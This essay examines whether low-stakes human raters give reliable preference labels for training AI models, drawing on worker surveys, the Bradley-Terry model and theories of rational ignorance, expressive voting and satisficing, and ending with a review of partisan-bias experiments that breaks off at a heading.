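# Low-stakes human raters and the reliability of feedback used to train AI

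## Who rates AI answers, and what depends on the rating for them?

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude train them partly on human judgement. People compare or score a model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to give more of the kind of answers they preferred. A rater is anyone, whether a paid contractor or an ordinary user, whose judgements help train a model or test a finished one. Most raters have low stakes, meaning that they personally gain or lose little depending on whether a judgement is right. A rater who chooses the worse of two medical answers usually goes on to the next pair and, unlike a patient choosing between treatments, doesn't bear the result.

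Economists and political scientists have developed theories and run many experiments on what people say when nothing depends on their answers. How far this work applies to raters depends on what a company does with their ratings and what the raters can lose.

### From a rating to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, then to imitate sample answers that people wrote. Imitation has limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that politeness, tone and safety have no single correct answer to copy, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

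In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces two answers to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the company stores the choice as a preference label. In PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements by 1,500 people in 75 countries, one participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. Another's was Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source, and the participant preferred this second answer. The label does not record why. The participant may have known the fact, or may just have liked the longer and more careful wording.

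The company then fits a reward model, a second model that predicts how raters would score an answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, a rater picks A half the time. If A leads by 1, the probability that a rater picks A is 73%; by 2, 88%; by 3, 95%. To fit the scores, the company searches for those that make the recorded labels most probable. If 73 out of 100 raters preferred A, the best estimate of its lead is about 1. In practice, few prompts get 100 labels. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It learns from many different comparisons how to score answers that nobody has rated.

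The formula assumes that every answer has one quality score, that all raters respond to that score, and that their disagreements are random errors that become rarer as the gap between two answers' scores widens. Liu and colleagues note that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and ignoring these differences can bias the fitted scores. Some statisticians therefore multiply the gap by a reliability number, β, for each rater. At β = 1 the formula is unchanged, and near zero the rater is almost equally likely to pick either answer. With β = 0.25, a rater facing a gap of 2 picks the better answer only 62% of the time instead of 88%. This still assumes a person is equally reliable on cooking and tax law, so some newer versions let β vary with the kind of prompt.

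The calculation does not include what the raters stood to gain or lose. The 27 people who chose B count the same whether they saw merit in it, misread the prompt or clicked without reading.

In the last step the company trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. It subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point:

average score − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

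The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, so mistakes in the ratings may grow during training. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions about the rater.

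### The people who do the rating

Large AI companies buy much of this work from outside vendors. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, linked Google and Microsoft to 15 vendors each. Some vendors employ staff or hire contractors to serve a client, while others run platforms where many people pick up tasks one at a time.

Google's raters work largely for vendors such as GlobalLogic and Telus. Much of what outsiders know about their conditions comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced in September of that year. The report draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 long interviews. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. The survey's percentages are best read as rough, because a union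 and an advocacy group recruited the respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably drew in people with grievances. The sample also includes content moderators and writers as well as raters.

The most common complaint is too little time. Of the respondents, 69% had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the time per task for contracted raters of Google's AI had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. A Telus worker described having five minutes to review a video that might run for three hours, and being paid for five minutes even if the review took ten. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy with guidance documents that did not cover the range of answers coming in.

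Google also changed which prompts its raters may skip. Until late 2024, GlobalLogic told them to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", for instance in coding or mathematics. TechCrunch found that under the new instructions they should "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", but rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the background. According to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. The point about style is fair, since a person who knows no chemistry can still see that an answer is rambling. But that person's overall score mixes a judgement of the prose with a guess about the chemistry, and the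 note helps only if someone later uses it to discount the score.

OpenAI has a similar workforce. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described hundreds of contractors who read real users' ChatGPT conversations. For each prompt, they summarise what they believe the user wanted, then rate and criticise a set of generated replies. The user never takes part, so the ratings depend on the contractor's guess about what the user wanted rather than the user's own view.

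Crowdworkers, who take tasks one at a time from an online platform, have even looser ties. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British man who was paid $15 an hour to question AI systems and judge their replies. Over three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they spend hours of unpaid time looking for good tasks.

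Professionals are at the other end of the market. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. But Mercor, one of the largest firms in this trade, pays its 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own tally, put advertised pay for law, medicine and finance in early December 2026 at $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform. Many who take the work have few alternatives. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists people who have lost corporate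 jobs, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees, as well as full-time workers who want a second income.

Besides grading answers, these professionals often write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. A computer can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, and AI companies have spent billions of dollars having experts create one. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature in The Verge, follows a former content marketer it calls Katya. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. Nobody told her whose model the work was for, and managers referred only to "the client".

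Ordinary users are by far the largest group of raters, and they are unpaid. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users. Chatbots commonly have buttons for approving or disapproving an answer, and sometimes show two answers side by side and ask which is better. On public comparison sites, visitors type a prompt, see replies from two models and vote. For most users, rating is incidental to whatever else they are doing.

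### What a rater can gain or lose

Four different things may depend on a rating, and the groups differ in which of them they have.

| Raters | Pay tied to accuracy | Continued access to work | Influence on the model | Living with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors for large labs | Seldom; mostly an hourly wage | Yes | Small for each label | No |
| Crowdworkers | Sometimes, where a client can reject work | Yes | Small for each label | No |
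| Professionals | Seldom; a higher hourly wage | Yes, project by project | Larger where they write rubrics | Rarely |
| Ordinary users | No | No | Very small for each click | Yes |

A company can tie pay to accuracy only if it knows the right answer, and for most prompts it doesn't. Vendors therefore mix in tasks whose answers they know, or have a second person review the work. Telus, for example, grades its raters weekly on quality-control tasks. Such checks seem to affect who keeps the job more than how much each rater earns. A rater with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity, "No matter what we do, we're going to get paid the same". When a reviewer checks the work, raters are in effect graded on whether they agree with the reviewer. A former worker at Outlier, another platform, was a business expert whose answer was marked down by someone who wasn't. Managers often preferred not to handle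 appeals and advised doing more tasks to raise the average. Raters who have had this experience have some reason to guess the reviewer's opinion and give that as their answer.

Raters have much more at stake in keeping their access to work. Of the survey's respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those went without pay during the suspension. So "low-stakes" raters are still paid and monitored. Many are financially insecure, and a vendor can shut them out overnight. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and the reasons workers give for losing work mostly have little to do with whether a judgement was true. The person in charge of Google's rating projects told one team to complete tasks faster or lose their jobs. An Outlier worker was locked out for three months after what looked like an automatic flag, until a friendly manager stepped in.

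Highly paid work is not very secure either. Katya's first project stopped after two days and was gone within the week. In VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, contractors on a Mercor project that analysed videos for Instagram and Facebook say it ended suddenly, though they had expected it to run until December. Earnings also depend on satisfying each platform's "unique and mysterious" productivity measures, as The Verge's feature, excerpted by Longreads, describes them. Talking about pay may also be risky. Fortune (2025) covered a labour complaint in which a leader of Google's "super-raters" at GlobalLogic objected to a new policy on workers' online discussions, which had followed a union survey about wages.

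All of this evidence comes from surveys and workers' own accounts, not from a study that varied what raters stood to gain or lose and measured the effect on their ratings. Workers who never learn why they lost access cannot rule out that their judgements were at fault, so vendors' records might show more dismissals for bad ratings than the interviews suggest. Still, raters can respond only to the incentives they can see, and those reward speed, steady output and not standing out.

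Raters have a stake in their influence on the model only if they care how it turns out. Some do; the workers in the survey often took pride in shaping an AI's answers. But one preference label among very many hardly changes a reward model, and a rater who does not know whose model it is cannot see the effect. A rubric criterion can have more influence, because an expert who writes a bad one may distort the score of every answer graded with it.

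Ordinary users seem to be the exception among raters because they have to live with the answer. This gives them good reason to care whether it is true, but no particular reason to rate it carefully. A wrong answer about a drug dose or a visa deadline can hurt them, but the harm comes from believing it, and rating it adds no further harm. A user who approves a false answer is no worse off than one who believes it and doesn't rate it. Users also often rate an answer before they could have found out whether it was true.

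Paid raters mostly lack even the first of these. A lawyer who gives a client bad advice risks a complaint or a lawsuit, but the $400 an hour for rating AI answers comes, as PYMNTS puts it, "with no client involved". Some raters may even have a reason to rate badly. In the union survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and if they are right, good ratings would help bring about something they fear.

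### Where human ratings still enter training in 2026

Automatic checks and AI feedback have replaced much of the work that human raters did in early RLHF systems. In mathematics and programming, developers use a program that compares the result with the known answer or runs the code, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Elsewhere, they use a language model to pick the better of two answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an influential example of AI feedback, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and an AI evaluator then supplies the preference labels.

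Neither substitute removes the need for people. An automatic check works only where someone can define a correct result, and it doesn't measure tone, tact or helpfulness. AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising text, at far lower cost, but any bias in the AI judge passes to the model it trains. Liu and colleagues write that many developers therefore keep some human supervision as a reference point, and that researchers are working on ways to correct many cheap AI labels with a small set of good human ones. An error in that small set would matter more than the same error did when people labelled everything.

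AI companies now use human judgement mainly for questions without an answer key. The OpenAI contractors Cox described were training ChatGPT to stop presenting itself as a person and to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. No program can settle whether a reply is too flattering. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Professionals write and apply rubrics in law, medicine and finance. Companies still use human judgement as the standard when they test a finished model, although AI judges do a growing share of that work too.

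Demand for this labour has kept rising. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, by Hornstein and Weinberg, reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, now takes in nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million. Revenue is a rough measure of how much the ratings matter, because some of the money is for sample answers and rubrics, and an hour of a doctor's time costs many times as much as an hour of crowdwork.

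## Why would having nothing at stake change what people say?

A rater who knows which of two answers is better can pick it as easily as the worse one, so it isn't obvious why having nothing at stake should make the choice worse. Economists and political scientists have faced the same puzzle with voters and survey respondents, whose answers hardly ever change what happens to them. Their theories give four explanations. People may not bother to find out the answer, may come to believe whatever is pleasant, may say what they enjoy saying, or may stop thinking once they have an acceptable answer.

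All four theories are older than AI chatbots. The evidence for them comes from elections, surveys and everyday life, so applying them to raters is an inference.

### Not bothering to find out

The theory of rational ignorance comes from the economist Anthony Downs. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), he imagined a voter who wants whichever government would benefit them most. Information helps the voter choose, but even free information takes time to absorb, so a sensible person gathers more only while it is worth more than the time it takes. In a large election, more information is worth almost nothing to the voter, because one vote changes the result only if it breaks a tie. Downs concluded that it would be irrational for most citizens to study politics in order to vote, even if they would lose a lot under the wrong government.

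Such voters still pick up some news from the car radio or a newspaper at the barber's. They also use party ideologies as a shortcut, since a voter who knows roughly where a party stands needn't study each of its policies. They believe what they say and want the right answer, but they haven't made the effort to check theirs.

Downs allowed for exceptions. Some people enjoy being well informed, and lobbyists need to be. Few people lobby on any one policy, so each of them has a real chance of affecting it. The professional who writes a rubric is probably the rater most like a lobbyist.

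Ignorance of this kind might be harmless if people's errors cancelled out. Caplan (2006) explains this argument in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* before arguing against it. If 99% of voters know nothing and choose at random between two candidates, each candidate gets about 49.5% of the vote from them, and the informed 1% decide the election. Similarly, when 787 people at a contest guessed the weight of an ox, their average was off by only a pound.

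Random errors do more damage to a reward model than to an election, because the model has to learn not only which answer is better but by how much. If the informed 1% of raters all preferred answer A and the rest clicked at random, A would get 50.5% of the labels. The Bradley-Terry formula would turn that into a reward difference of only 0.02, which is close to zero. The argument that errors cancel out also depends on their being random, which Caplan denies.

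### Believing what is pleasant

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argues that people want true beliefs but also comfortable or flattering ones. A nationalist, for example, enjoys thinking that foreign products are junk. Caplan treats irrationality, meaning the distance between someone's belief and the unbiased one, as a good that people buy. Its price is whatever they lose by acting on the false belief. He draws an ordinary demand curve for it, so people buy more as the price falls.

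A voter can expect to lose very little by being wrong about a policy. Suppose policy A would leave a voter $10,000 better off than policy B, and the voter wrongly believes the opposite. The mistake costs $10,000 only if that one vote decides the result. If the chance of that is 1 in 10 million, the expected cost is a tenth of a cent. Caplan, who calls his theory rational irrationality, compares such voters to diners at an all-you-can-eat buffet, who eat until another bite would give them no pleasure.

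Caplan argues that people can hold a false belief without first working out the truth and rejecting it. They reason normally on topics where they have no emotional attachment to an answer. Where they do have one, they believe whatever feels best, but keep a "lookout" for questions on which a false belief would harm them. When they notice such a harm, they think harder, and then weigh it against the discomfort of giving up the belief. They are mostly unaware of doing any of this. Caplan's economics students got angry when he told them that pushing up wages causes unemployment, but they didn't ask for a million dollars when they applied for jobs. Stalin let ideologues take over Soviet genetics but left the physicists alone, because he wanted an atomic bomb.

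In this theory, people sincerely believe what they say and are often very sure of it. In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001), Caplan argues that rational ignorance explains why people know so little about politics and religion, but not why their errors lean one way or why they are so certain.

A stake of a few cents might be enough to make raters careful if they resemble the people Caplan is interested in, who give up irrationality as soon as it noticeably hurts them. Caplan admits, though, that economic theory does little to predict how steeply demand for irrationality falls as the personal loss from it grows. Murphy (2016), in *The willingness-to-pay for Caplanian irrationality*, argues that people remain irrational even when they lose substantially by it. His examples include paying extra for locally produced goods and not vaccinating one's children. Some of these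 may have other explanations, since a person can prefer local food without any false belief about it. The failure to vaccinate is more convincing, because the parents' own children bear the risk.

Asking raters to imagine having to act on the answer would be cheaper than paying them. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Is Your Rationality on Standby?* discusses imagined stakes as a way for people to test their own beliefs, but expresses doubt that imagination is reliable enough and recommends betting markets with real money.

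Critics say Caplan puts too much weight on incentives. In Cato Unbound's *Truth Isn’t Self-Evident; Mistake Isn’t Deliberate* (2006), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman points out that many religious believers think their salvation, the highest possible stake, depends on holding the right beliefs. Yet religions contradict one another, so most believers must be wrong. Caplan's partial reply is that soldiers whose religion promises paradise to those who die in battle still mostly prefer defeat to death, which suggests that they begin to doubt the promise when acting on it would kill them. *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* also objects that unchosen ignorance explains the public's economic errors better than deliberate error does. "Deliberate" isn't quite fair to Caplan, because the voters he describes don't know they are wrong. But Friedman's example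 shows that a stake helps only people who suspect they may be mistaken and have some way to find out. A rater who has never heard that two drugs interact dangerously will approve an answer recommending both, whatever the reward for being right.

### Saying what one enjoys saying

In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky start from the same tiny chance of deciding an election and argue that fully rational voters will not consistently vote for the outcomes they prefer. Lomasky explained why in *The Booth and Consequences*, an essay in Reason for the 1992 presidential election. Football fans cheer because they like supporting their team, not because they have calculated that one more cheer might tip the match, and Lomasky thinks people mostly vote for the same kind of reason. An expressive answer is one somebody gives for the satisfaction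 of saying it, not because they judge it most likely to be true.

Lomasky imagines a referendum on taxing everyone $100 to help the poor. If a voter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, voting yes has an expected cost of one cent. If each voter gets a dollar's worth of satisfaction from supporting the poor, the tax passes unanimously, even though each would have refused it if the decision had been theirs alone. The same arithmetic applies to malice. A bigoted voter loses nothing, unlike a bigoted shopkeeper who loses money by turning customers away, and the secret ballot prevents retaliation.

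Caplan's "rationally irrational" voters believe what they say, while expressive voters may not. In his example, an expressive voter knows that tariffs make the country poorer but supports them because he enjoys showing his patriotism. A rationally irrational voter supports them because he believes they make the country richer. Caplan thinks the second kind is far more common, because few people who support a policy think it does harm. That seems right for tariffs, but it may not hold for raters, who can often compare two answers and see which is more accurate.

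Whether an expressive choice is dishonest depends on what the rater was asked. A rater who is asked which answer is more accurate and knowingly picks the less accurate one is misreporting. But if the instructions ask only which answer the rater prefers, choosing the one that praises the rater's own country is honest. Hamlin and Jennings (2011), in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, similarly do not treat expressive views as less genuine than practical ones, since a person can hold both even when they conflict. If the company then uses the rater's preference as evidence of accuracy, the label is still misleading.

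### Doing just enough

The fourth theory comes from research on surveys. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, divides answering a question into four steps: understanding the question, searching memory, combining what is found into a judgement, and matching that judgement to one of the options. People who do all four thoroughly are optimising. In weak satisficing, respondents go through every step, but less carefully. In strong satisficing, they skip the memory search and the judgement, and pick something that looks reasonable. They may agree with any statement they are given, choose the middle of a scale, or answer at random.

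Krosnick's satisficer wants to finish without much trouble. They avoid the effort of thinking, even about things they already know, whereas Downs's voter avoids the effort of learning something new. A doctor who knows which of two medical answers is dangerous can still miss it if they skim. A weak satisficer at least loosely believes their answer, while a strong satisficer hasn't formed a belief about it.

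Respondents are more likely to satisfice when questions are harder and when they have less ability or motivation. Their motivation depends partly on how tired they are, how much they care about the topic, and whether they think the survey will have useful consequences. So a lack of stakes is only one of several causes of satisficing.

The best evidence in Krosnick's review concerns the order of the options. When people read the options themselves, every order effect researchers found favoured the ones near the top of the list, but when an interviewer read them aloud, nearly all the effects favoured the last ones. Krosnick argues that people look for reasons to accept the first option they consider, usually find one, and then tire. The effects were stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills, which fits this explanation. These studies didn't vary what respondents stood to gain or lose,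 but they suggest that a hurried rater who reads two answers on a screen will tend to favour the one they read first.

### Four motives in one sum

All four theories fit into one sum. Suppose a rater chooses an answer and an amount of effort so as to get the largest total of:

(pivotality × value of a better model) + (chance of a check × reward × chance of passing) + (pleasure of the answer) − (cost of effort)

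Pivotality is the chance that one person's answer changes the collective result. *Democracy, Academic Philosophy* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2011) uses Brennan and Lomasky's formula to explain that in an election, this chance falls slowly as more people vote but very steeply once one side has even a slight expected lead. If 50,000 voters each choose by tossing a fair coin, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 280, and doubling the number of voters lowers it only to about 1 in 400. But if each of the 50,000 has a 51% chance of voting for the leader, the chance of a tie drops to about 1 in 6 million.

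Each preference label moves the fitted scores a little, even if nearly all the others point the same way, so it doesn't have to break a tie to have an effect. A label's pivotality is therefore better thought of as its share of influence, roughly 1 part in 50,000 for a model trained on 50,000 labels. The share can be larger on a narrow topic. If only 40 of the labels concern visa rules, each is a fortieth of the direct evidence on them, though the rater can't know this.

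In an example with invented numbers, a rater would pay $100 to have the model trained on 50,000 right labels instead of 50,000 wrong ones. A quick look takes 10 cents' worth of effort and gives the rater a 60% chance of picking the right answer, while careful reading takes 60 cents' worth and gives a 90% chance. The company checks 5% of labels, and passing a check is worth $10 to the rater, mainly because it helps them keep the work. The topic is dull, so neither answer is more pleasant to choose. The hourly wage is left out because the rater gets it either way.

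| | Quick look | Careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the model | 0.12 cents | 0.18 cents |
| Expected reward from checks | 30 cents | 45 cents |
| Pleasure of the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Effort | −10 cents | −60 cents |
| Total | 20.12 cents | −14.82 cents |

Careful reading takes an extra 50 cents' worth of effort, but its influence on the model is worth only an extra 0.06 cents to the rater. For influence alone to justify the effort, a better model would have to be worth more than $83,000 to this one person. The company's checks on 5% of labels add 250 times as much value to careful reading as influence does, but that is still not enough to justify the effort. If the company checked 20% of labels, the rater would come out about 10 cents ahead by reading carefully.

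A rater's influence is negligible only to a selfish rater, though. If a better model were worth just a hundredth of a cent to each of ChatGPT's 900 million users, it would be worth $90,000 altogether, and a rater who cared about users as much as about themselves would read carefully even if nobody checked their work. Caplan makes a similar point about exhaust fumes. If one driver's emissions cost each of a million people a tenth of a cent, the driver loses only a tenth of a cent, but everyone together loses $1,000. Most people care about strangers somewhat, but less than they care about themselves, and caring is harder for the many contractors who don't know whose model they are training.

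Now suppose the prompt is about the rater's political party, and choosing the answer that flatters the party gives the rater 5 cents' worth of pleasure. A wrong label costs this rater at most 0.2 cents through its influence on the model, so without checks the rater picks the flattering answer. With a 5% chance of a check, picking an answer that is sure to fail costs an expected 50 cents, so the rater picks the accurate one. Checks work only if the checker marks the accurate answer as right, and a checker who supports the same party might reward the flattering one.

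As the number of labels grows, each one has less influence, but the satisfaction of giving an opinion stays the same, so it counts for relatively more. *Ethical voting and expressive voting* (Osborne, 2025) includes a model of voting built on the same assumption. Hamlin and Jennings describe a committee member who prefers one option for its results and another for what it expresses. When she decides alone, she weighs both considerations. As the committee grows, the results depend less on her, and beyond some size she picks the option that expresses her views.

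The sum doesn't include what the rater believes, so rational irrationality and expressive voting both appear in it as pleasure from a wrong answer, even though only the expressive rater might know the answer is wrong.

### What errors each theory predicts

If the theories are right, they should leave different errors in the labels.

| Theory | Does the rater believe the answer? | Expected errors | What should reduce them |
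|---|---|---|---|
| Rational ignorance | Yes, without having checked it | Scattered, or following easy cues such as length and a confident tone | Facts that are quick to look up, or a reward that covers the time |
| Satisficing | Loosely, or not at all | Scattered, or following length and position; more of them on hard tasks and late in a shift | Easier or shorter tasks, and checks |
| Rational irrationality | Yes, often with great confidence | In the same direction among people with the same loyalties, mainly on topics tied to identity | A cost of error that the rater notices and that outweighs the comfort |
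| Expressive voting | Not necessarily | In the same direction among people with the same loyalties, mainly on topics tied to identity | A reward for accuracy greater than the pleasure of the answer |

Rational irrationality and expressive voting predict the same pattern of errors, so researchers cannot distinguish them from labels alone. Paying people for accuracy might partly distinguish them. Someone who already knew the right answer can give it immediately, while someone who sincerely believes the wrong one has to reconsider first and may still get it wrong.

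Errors from ignorance and haste don't always cancel out. If most hurried raters treat length as a sign of quality, their mistakes will favour longer answers, and collecting more labels from similar raters won't remove the bias. Political loyalty can also serve as a shortcut. Downs's voters rely on party ideology because it saves time, and a rater who knows nothing about a tax proposal might likewise trust the answer that sounds like their own party. The resulting label looks the same as one from a rater who chose the answer because they enjoyed it. One way to tell the two raters apart is to give them the relevant fact. A rater who was using party as a shortcut should accept the fact and change the label, while one who was enjoying the answer should look for reasons to reject it.

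Researchers can also easily mistake an honest error for misreporting. More survey respondents say they voted in the last election than official records confirm, and researchers long assumed that some were lying to look respectable. Krosnick describes attempts to make people comfortable admitting they hadn't voted, which did not reduce the false claims. Warning respondents that memories of different elections are easy to confuse, and asking them to think carefully, did reduce them.

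### How far is a rater like a voter?

Voting takes time and brings the voter almost no personal return, and Brennan and Lomasky's theory is partly an attempt to explain why anyone does it. Paid raters need no such explanation, because they do it for the money. Ordinary users are more like voters, since clicking the disapproval button brings them little benefit. They also seem similar to Hamlin and Jennings' example of someone who complains to a local newspaper to vent, knowing that it will change nothing. If users click for the same reason, their ratings will come disproportionately from people who are annoyed or delighted.

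Unlike voters, who keep their vote however badly they use it, paid raters can also lose their work. In the sum above, that gives a company far more influence over raters than any appeal to the quality of the model would. Companies can train and test raters as well. Downs thought a government couldn't force citizens to be well informed, partly because nobody agrees on what they ought to know and partly because their knowledge is hard to measure. A company faces the same problem when raters judge whether a reply is tactful or too flattering, but not when a question has a known answer.

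Hamlin and Jennings argue that expression needs at least a possible audience, although people can be their own audience. Raters seldom have much of an audience, so they probably get less pleasure from expressing themselves than people do at a football match or a dinner party. When a reviewer will read a rater's written reasons, the rater has an audience, but frank expression is risky because the reviewer has power over the rater's work.

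Rating differs from voting most in its subject matter. Elections are nearly always about parties and groups, but most rating tasks are about things like spreadsheet formulas, cover letters and recipes, where nobody feels loyal to one of the answers. Under Caplan's own theory, people reason normally about such topics. So for most paid rating, the relevant theories are rational ignorance and satisficing. Rational ignorance should matter most when a prompt is outside the rater's knowledge and checking it would take longer than the time allowed, as with the Gemini raters whom GlobalLogic told not to skip specialist prompts. Satisficing can happen even when raters know the subject, and should be most common in long comparisons, under tight time targets and towards the end of a shift.

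Expressive voting and rational irrationality should apply to a smaller set of tasks, such as prompts about abortion, immigration, religion, or a war the rater's country fought in. They may also apply when a rater's self-image is involved, as when a lawyer judges whether an AI's legal advice is as good as a lawyer's. If a rater can test a program by running it, and does so, none of the four theories gives much reason to expect errors.

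Ordinary users are harder to classify, because their prompts are often about themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot to assess their business plan would enjoy hearing that it is good, even though no political loyalty is involved. Caplan's theory predicts that the user will be harder to please if they are about to put their savings into the plan, because believing false praise could lose them money. A user who is only daydreaming about the business can enjoy the praise and approve the answer without risking anything. A click of approval from either user would look the same to the company, which couldn't tell from it how much the user had at stake.

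## Do people give more partisan answers when nothing depends on them?

Expressive voting and rational irrationality both predict that people will give more identity-congenial answers, which favour their own group or self-image, when mistakes have no consequences for them. Politics is a good place to look for such answers because supporters of rival parties often disagree about plain facts. Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, most of that time under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. In a 1988 national survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had got better, compared with only about 30% of strong Democrats.

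Those Democrats may have been misinformed, or they may have been reluctant to give Reagan credit. Since 2004, researchers have tried to find out which by offering randomly chosen participants money for correct answers. If the gap between the parties is smaller among people offered money, part of it probably didn't reflect firm belief. These experiments vary the stakes, but the participants answered survey questions or voted in small groups, and none rated AI answers.

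### A few cents for being right

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, start from a simple model of someone choosing between two answers:

value of an answer = (1 + payment) × (chance it is right) + (pleasure of cheering, if it favours one's party)

The 1 stands for the satisfaction of giving an honest answer, and the other quantities are measured against it. Suppose a Democrat thinks the pro-Democratic answer has a 30% chance of being right and the pro-Republican one 70%. Without payment, she gives the pro-Democratic answer if cheering is worth more than 0.4 to her. With a payment of 1 for a correct answer, cheering has to be worth more than 0.8. But if she thinks the two answers are equally likely, no payment will change her answer, because both give her the same chance of being paid and she enjoys giving the pro-Democratic one more.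 So if a gap between the parties remains when people are paid, they may sincerely disagree, or they may just not know the answer.

In October 2008, the researchers asked 626 Americans, including 419 Democrats and Republicans, twelve factual questions. About half got one entry in a draw for a $200 gift card for each correct answer, which made a correct answer worth roughly 17 cents. Answers were scored from 0 (most Republican) to 1 (most Democratic). On the eight questions where the parties clearly differed in the unpaid group, the average gap was 11.8% of the scale without payment and 5.3% with it, a fall of 55%. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the fall, since a gap that is large partly by chance tends to be smaller in another group, but only slightly, because just two of the ten political questions were dropped.

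A second experiment, on Mechanical Turk in 2012, offered some people between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. Others were also offered 20% to 33% of that amount for choosing "don't know". A third group got a flat bonus whatever they answered, and in that group the average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was 14.5% of the scale. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap by 60%, to 5.8%, and paying for "don't know" as well reduced it by 80%, to 2.8%. For the question about the change in unemployment under George W. Bush, these averages imply gaps of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points respectively.

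People who were also paid for answering "don't know" chose it 48% of the time, and the gap between the parties was 2.8%, compared with 5.8% among people paid only for correct answers. Bullock and colleagues conclude that at least half of the 5.8% gap came from people who knew that they didn't know the answer. That is plausible, but the figure depends on the scoring, which gave every "don't know" the same value for both parties and so counted it as unbiased. Replacing a random 48% of the answers in the group paid only for correct answers with "don't know" would have reduced its gap to about 3.0%, very close to the 2.8% they found. Paying for "don't know" therefore removed many partisan answers, but the remaining answers seem to have been about as partisan as before.

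### Asking people to be accurate

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked national samples of Americans about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol. They called an error congenial if it made the person's own party look good and uncongenial if it made the other party look good, and measured bias as the difference between the two rates. Across their surveys in 2004 and 2008, 39.6% of unpaid answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial ones, a bias of 11.5 points. When people received $1 or $2 for each correct answer, the bias was 6.1 points.

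In the 2008 survey, a third group got no money. Instead, a message in red told them that it was "really important that you answer these questions as accurately as you can". This worked about as well as $2 an answer:

| 2008 survey | Congenial errors | Correct | Uncongenial errors | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |
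| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |

The appeal made people less biased but hardly more accurate. They made fewer errors that favoured their own party, but more that favoured the other one. An AI company that only checked whether its raters leaned towards one party would count this as a success, even though the share of correct judgements had barely changed. The appeal also involved some stakes, because it promised to tell people how many questions they had got right, and some may have cared about their score. The estimates are also noisy. The 6.6-point fall in bias has a standard error of 3.5, and Prior and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for an effect in the predicted direction to reach statistical significance.

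Two other results are relevant to raters. Incentives reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics but made no difference to those who knew little, as one would expect if incentives can only draw out knowledge people already have. When the question mentioned President Bush by name, bias grew, though this change was only marginally significant, and incentives had only about half as much effect, though that difference could easily be chance. Both changes fit the idea that a political cue prompts people to answer in support of their side.

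### Forty-four studies together

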